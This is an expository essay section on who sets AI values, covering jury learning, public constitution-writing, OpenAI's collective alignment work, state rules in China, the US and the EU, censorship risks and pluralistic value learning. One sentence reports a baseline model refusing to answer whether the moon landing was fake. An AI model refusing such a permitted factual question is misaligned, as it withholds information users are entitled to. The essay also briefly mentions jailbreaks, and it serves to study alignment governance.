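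Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, treat disagreement as information. Their method lets a developer state whose judgments count, and in what proportion. It has four steps:

1. The developer collects labels along with facts about each labeler, such as gender, race and political affiliation. Gordon and colleagues used 107,620 social media comments, each with ratings from five people, out of a pool of 17,280. The scale ran from 0 (not toxic) to 4 (extremely toxic).
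2. A model learns to predict how each labeler would rate a new comment. It combines a language model, which processes the comment, with the kind of system that recommends films. Like a film recommender, it uses both the person's own past ratings and those of similar people.
3. The developer describes who should fill each of twelve seats on a jury, for example four Black women and eight people of any background.
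4. The program randomly picks labelers who fit the descriptions, predicts their ratings and averages them. It repeats this with 100 different juries and takes the median result. A comment counts as toxic if the result is at least 1, which stands for "slightly toxic".

The program also searches for the smallest change to the jury that would reverse its verdict. Suppose the model predicts that members of one group would rate a comment 2 and everyone else would rate it 0.6. If three of the twelve jurors come from that group, the average is 0.95 and the comment counts as harmless. Adding a fourth in place of another juror raises the average to 1.07 and makes the comment count as toxic, so the developer can see that the verdict depends on one seat.

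On the original data, labelers disagreed 35.9 percent of the time about whether a comment was toxic. Jury learning predicted individual ratings with an average error of 0.61 points, compared with 0.90 for a standard classifier that makes one prediction for everybody. The standard classifier's error was highest for Black labelers, at 1.12, and jury learning reduced it to 0.65.

Gordon and colleagues then asked moderators of online communities to design juries, and analyzed the answers of 16. The share of non-White people was 2.9 times as high in these juries as among the original labelers, and the share of non-binary people was 31.5 times as high. The juries reversed an average of 13.6 percent of the standard classifier's decisions, mostly on comments that people disagreed about more than usual. Jury learning was also more accurate at predicting the average rating of the people who had labeled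 a comment, with an error of 0.27 compared with 0.41, so some of the reversals may come from better predictions rather than from the choice of jurors.

The method makes the choice of jurors visible, but the developer still makes that choice. Gordon and colleagues warn that a developer who picks racist jurors, on purpose or by accident, will get a racist classifier. They also worry that a platform could blame the jury for decisions that are the platform's responsibility. They recommend publishing the jury's composition so the people affected can object to it, much as lawyers can challenge the removal of jurors in an American court.

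The program only predicts what the jurors would say. Unlike real jurors, they never meet or hear an argument, and most never see the comment. The developer can also choose jurors only from people who have labeled data. A nursing home could use jury learning to give residents half the seats, but residents with dementia, whose doors are in question, are unlikely to have labeled anything.

### The public

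Asking the public brings in people whom no company employs or pays to label data. In 2023, Anthropic and the nonprofit Collective Intelligence Project wrote a constitution this way. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024) report recruiting 1,002 American adults who roughly matched the population in age, gender, income and region. They left out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because an earlier trial that included such people had produced poor data.

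The participants used Polis, a website where people vote on short statements and add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing constitution. Participants cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements, of which 275 remained after the researchers removed duplicates and anything irrelevant, hateful or unclear.

The researchers did not simply keep the most popular statements. A program sorted participants into groups that tended to vote alike, and found two. It then gave each statement s a score called group-aware consensus:

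GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Multiplying the two probabilities penalizes a statement that has weaker support in one group. Suppose the first group is twice as large as the second. A statement that 98 percent of the first group and 65 percent of the second support has 87 percent support overall, but it scores only 0.64. A statement with 86 percent support in both groups scores 0.74. The cutoff was 0.723, so only the second statement would go into the constitution, even though it has slightly less support overall. Huang and colleagues chose this cutoff because it gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's.

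*Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) objects that the process is still a kind of majority rule. The score avoids this problem only for minorities large and distinctive enough for the program to detect. Suppose deaf people are 2 percent of each group and all oppose a statement that everyone else supports. The statement scores 0.98 × 0.98, or 0.96, and easily passes.

About half of the ideas in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public version emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more, and it more often described good behavior to aim for than bad behavior to avoid. Anthropic's version borrowed from published sources such as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, while the public mostly came up with its own principles.

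Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same. The two models did about equally well at mathematics and general knowledge, and people who talked to both found little difference in how helpful or harmless they were. The public model showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test, and the difference was especially large for disability. When asked whether the moon landing was fake, the public model explained the evidence, while the other model refused to answer.

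These results show that public input need not make a model less capable, but not that the model follows the public's principles, which the researchers had no direct way to measure. Participants also agreed on most statements, probably in part because many were as general as "AI should be respectful". People who agree on that may still disagree about specific cases, and the researchers left the model to resolve conflicts between principles.

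For *Collective alignment* (2025), OpenAI showed about 1,000 people in 19 countries between 5 and 20 requests each on sensitive subjects. They ranked four possible responses to each request and explained their choices. A language model then ranked the same responses according to OpenAI's Model Spec, and people agreed with its rankings about 80 percent of the time. Most disagreements concerned political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

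The 80 percent figure may overstate how well the Spec matches people's preferences. The model that applied the Spec had already learned from data on human preferences, so it may have interpreted vague passages the way most people would like. OpenAI acknowledges this problem and also notes that all participants had to read English.

Researchers and a language model turned the disagreements into proposed changes, which OpenAI reviewed internally. It adopted some, deferred some and rejected others on principle or because they weren't feasible. It did not ask the participants whether the proposals reflected what they meant. Public input was therefore advisory, and it had the least influence on the rules that users can't override.

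A follow-up, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, 2026), examined the reasons behind people's rankings. It presents about 15,000 criteria that the earlier participants wrote or rated for 986 requests. In one request, a manager who considers women too emotional to lead asks how to avoid hiring them without being sued. Participants favored a clear moral objection but also a neutral tone that doesn't scold.

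The full dataset keeps both criteria. A shorter version keeps up to four highly rated criteria that don't conflict, and for this request it includes neither. Its criteria for this request are that the model should warn about legal penalties, challenge the stereotype, mention the business advantages of women leaders and not encourage men-only job advertisements. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that the shorter version often reflects the dominant views among participants. A developer who wants one clear instruction for each request has to leave out some of the disagreement, and someone has to choose the rule for what to leave out.

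Asking more people would not by itself change who decides. In 2026, nearly 81,000 users told Anthropic how they use AI and what they hope and fear from it, according to Anthropic's *Societal Impacts*. The survey collected their opinions but did not give them a vote on Claude's constitution. People can also vote in favor of misconduct. Drivers, for example, might well approve of rolling through stop signs.

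### States

A government can set standards that bind every company. In a democracy, voters can replace the government and courts can overrule it, which gives its standards an authority that no company or survey has.

China has gone furthest in regulating what models may learn and produce. According to Ball and Hackemann, its internet regulator enacted measures in August 2023 that require AI-generated content to reflect "socialist core values" and prohibit content that threatens national unity, social stability or the government's authority. To comply, companies remove problematic text from their training data and compile lists of forbidden keywords. The regulator reportedly also requires 20,000 to 70,000 test questions and a set of 5,000 to 10,000 requests that a model must refuse. About half of those requests concern political ideology or criticism of the Communist Party. The party's official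 newspaper, the People's Daily, has developed a collection of approved training text.

In a technical document issued in February 2024, a Chinese standards committee told developers to reject any source of training data in which more than 5 percent of the content was illegal or harmful. Because the limit applied to whole sources, a developer who counted criticism of the government as harmful would have to discard an entire news site if one article in fifteen contained it, even if the other fourteen were about football.

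Ball and Hackemann describe growing pressure from the Trump administration on companies to change their models, for instance by removing instructions about diversity, equity and inclusion. An executive order of July 2025 directed federal agencies to buy only language models that met standards of truth-seeking and ideological neutrality. Companies can still sell a different model to other customers, but training and maintaining two models is expensive, so a large customer's standard may end up applying to everyone. Someone also has to judge what is neutral, which is hardest on subjects where people disagree.

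The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, relies more on procedure. It requires developers of high-risk systems, such as those that screen job applicants, to examine their training data for biases that could lead to illegal discrimination. Ball and Hackemann add that the act obliges developers to disclose training methods and data to the authorities. Rules like these can force a developer to show how it decided whether a locked door is cruel, though they don't settle the question themselves.

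The weakness of state standards is that the government may be the wrongdoer. A regulator oversees a home that abuses its residents, but a government that suppresses reports of its own abuses may answer to nobody.

### The censor's toolkit

Ball and Hackemann argue that methods for keeping bad examples out of a model work equally well for a censor. A classifier that can learn to recognize instructions for making a bomb can also learn to recognize accounts of a massacre. Whoever defines "harmful" therefore determines whether the method protects people or silences them. Ball and Hackemann consider the danger urgent because more people now rely on AI for information, a few companies supply most of it, and many governments are becoming more authoritarian.

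They recognize that societies disagree about where free speech ends, so they define misuse narrowly. An application counts as misuse if it violates internationally recognized human rights, such as access to information, or if it serves a few powerful actors at the expense of users who can neither see nor challenge the decision.

Among the forms of control considered, filtering before pretraining is the most expensive, because it requires training a model from the beginning, but it also has the deepest effect. A model can't report an event that its training data never mentioned, unless later training or the user supplies the information. *Deep Ignorance* aims for this durability in order to keep dangerous knowledge out of models that anyone can alter, but the same durability would make censorship hard to undo.

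The effects can also cross borders. Ball and Hackemann cite studies in which Western models censored their answers when people wrote in Simplified Chinese. The developers probably did not intend this. Much of the available text in that language comes from an internet that the Chinese government controls, so the models were trained on text from which material had already been removed.

Even governments that can ban a model, as China has done with Western ones, may have a use for these methods, because their effects are harder to notice than a ban. People may not realize that a model has never learned about a protest, particularly if it answers everything else well.

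Another reply is that laws and courts prevent abuse, at least in liberal democracies. Ball and Hackemann partly agree. They expect the US constitution to stop the government from censoring models, but note that it may also protect a private company that slants its own models.

Some libertarians would stop alignment research altogether. They might welcome jailbreaks, prompts that get around a model's safety training, as protection against censorship. Ball and Hackemann oppose stopping the research because unsafe models also hurt people, and they cite reported suicides after conversations with chatbots. Jailbreaks offer little protection against data filtering, since no prompt can extract a fact that the model never learned.

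The evidence that alignment research has helped censors is weaker than the evidence that censors use similar methods. Most of the Chinese examples involve keyword lists and sets of forbidden questions, simple techniques that a government could have developed without safety research. The argument that alignment research will help censors in the future is stronger. A classifier that can distinguish abuse from a victim's complaint about it could also distinguish criticism of an official from a neutral mention of the official's name, which a keyword list can't do.

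Ball and Hackemann propose that developers disclose their alignment data and policies, at least to independent auditors, and that researchers build tests that can detect missing information and political bias without the developer's help. They also want to preserve competition, so that people who find a gap in one model can consult another. These measures would help most in countries where people can freely choose a model, and least where the government is the censor.

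### Learning more than one set of values

A developer has good reason to learn several standards instead of choosing one, because people's values differ widely. Zhang, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture*, surveyed 15,000 people in five countries and found substantial variation in which responses they preferred. Agarwal, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *PLURAL*, built training data from an international survey of values because existing models disproportionately reflect Western values.

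Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, separate what a value means from how much each person cares about it. They start with a list of values that matter in some setting. From demonstrations and comparisons, their method learns a reward function Vₖ for each value k, which scores how well an action serves it. It also learns a weight wᵢₖ for how much person i cares about that value. The person's overall reward is

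Rᵢ(s,a) = Σₖ wᵢₖ Vₖ(s,a)

Suppose locking a bedroom door scores 1 for safety and −1 for freedom, and leaving it open scores 0 for both. A resident with weights of 0.8 for safety and 0.2 for freedom gives locking a score of 0.6 and would want the door locked. A resident with weights of 0.3 and 0.7 gives it −0.4 and would want the door open. A system that knew both sets of weights could lock one door and leave the other open, so neither resident would have to live by the other's values.

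Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues test their method on two simulations, one of firefighters and one of drivers choosing routes through a road network based on Shanghai's. The values in the driving simulation are correlated, which makes it harder to learn how much each one matters to a driver. For example, if the fastest route is nearly always the cheapest too, it is hard to tell from a driver's choices whether they care more about time or money.

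When a decision affects several people, the developer still has to choose how to weigh their values against each other. Suppose the two residents share a front door. Averaging their weights gives 0.55 for safety and 0.45 for freedom, so locking scores 0.1 and the door stays locked, against the second resident's wishes. The developer could instead give more weight to whoever loses more, or hold a vote, but each rule favors somebody.

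A more serious problem arises when one group's values permit harm to another. Suppose some carers value order so highly that they approve of slapping a resident who refuses to go to bed. Even if the method learned their weights perfectly, a system that acted on those weights would approve of the slap. Filtering out antisocial preferences may not help, because the carers might believe that discipline is good for the resident. Leaving order off the list of values would prevent this, but then whoever wrote the list would have made the moral decision. The system also could no longer learn harmless preferences for a tidy room or regular meals.

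A developer could let people's values govern their own lives while setting common limits on what anyone may do to others. Residents could choose whether to have their own doors locked, for example, but a carer's values could never justify slapping a resident. OpenAI similarly separates defaults from hard rules, and has suggested that it might eventually offer several sets of defaults for people with different values.

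Somebody would still have to set the common limits and decide which choices affect only the person who makes them. A resident who chooses an open door may wander into the road at night, which also affects the driver who has to swerve.
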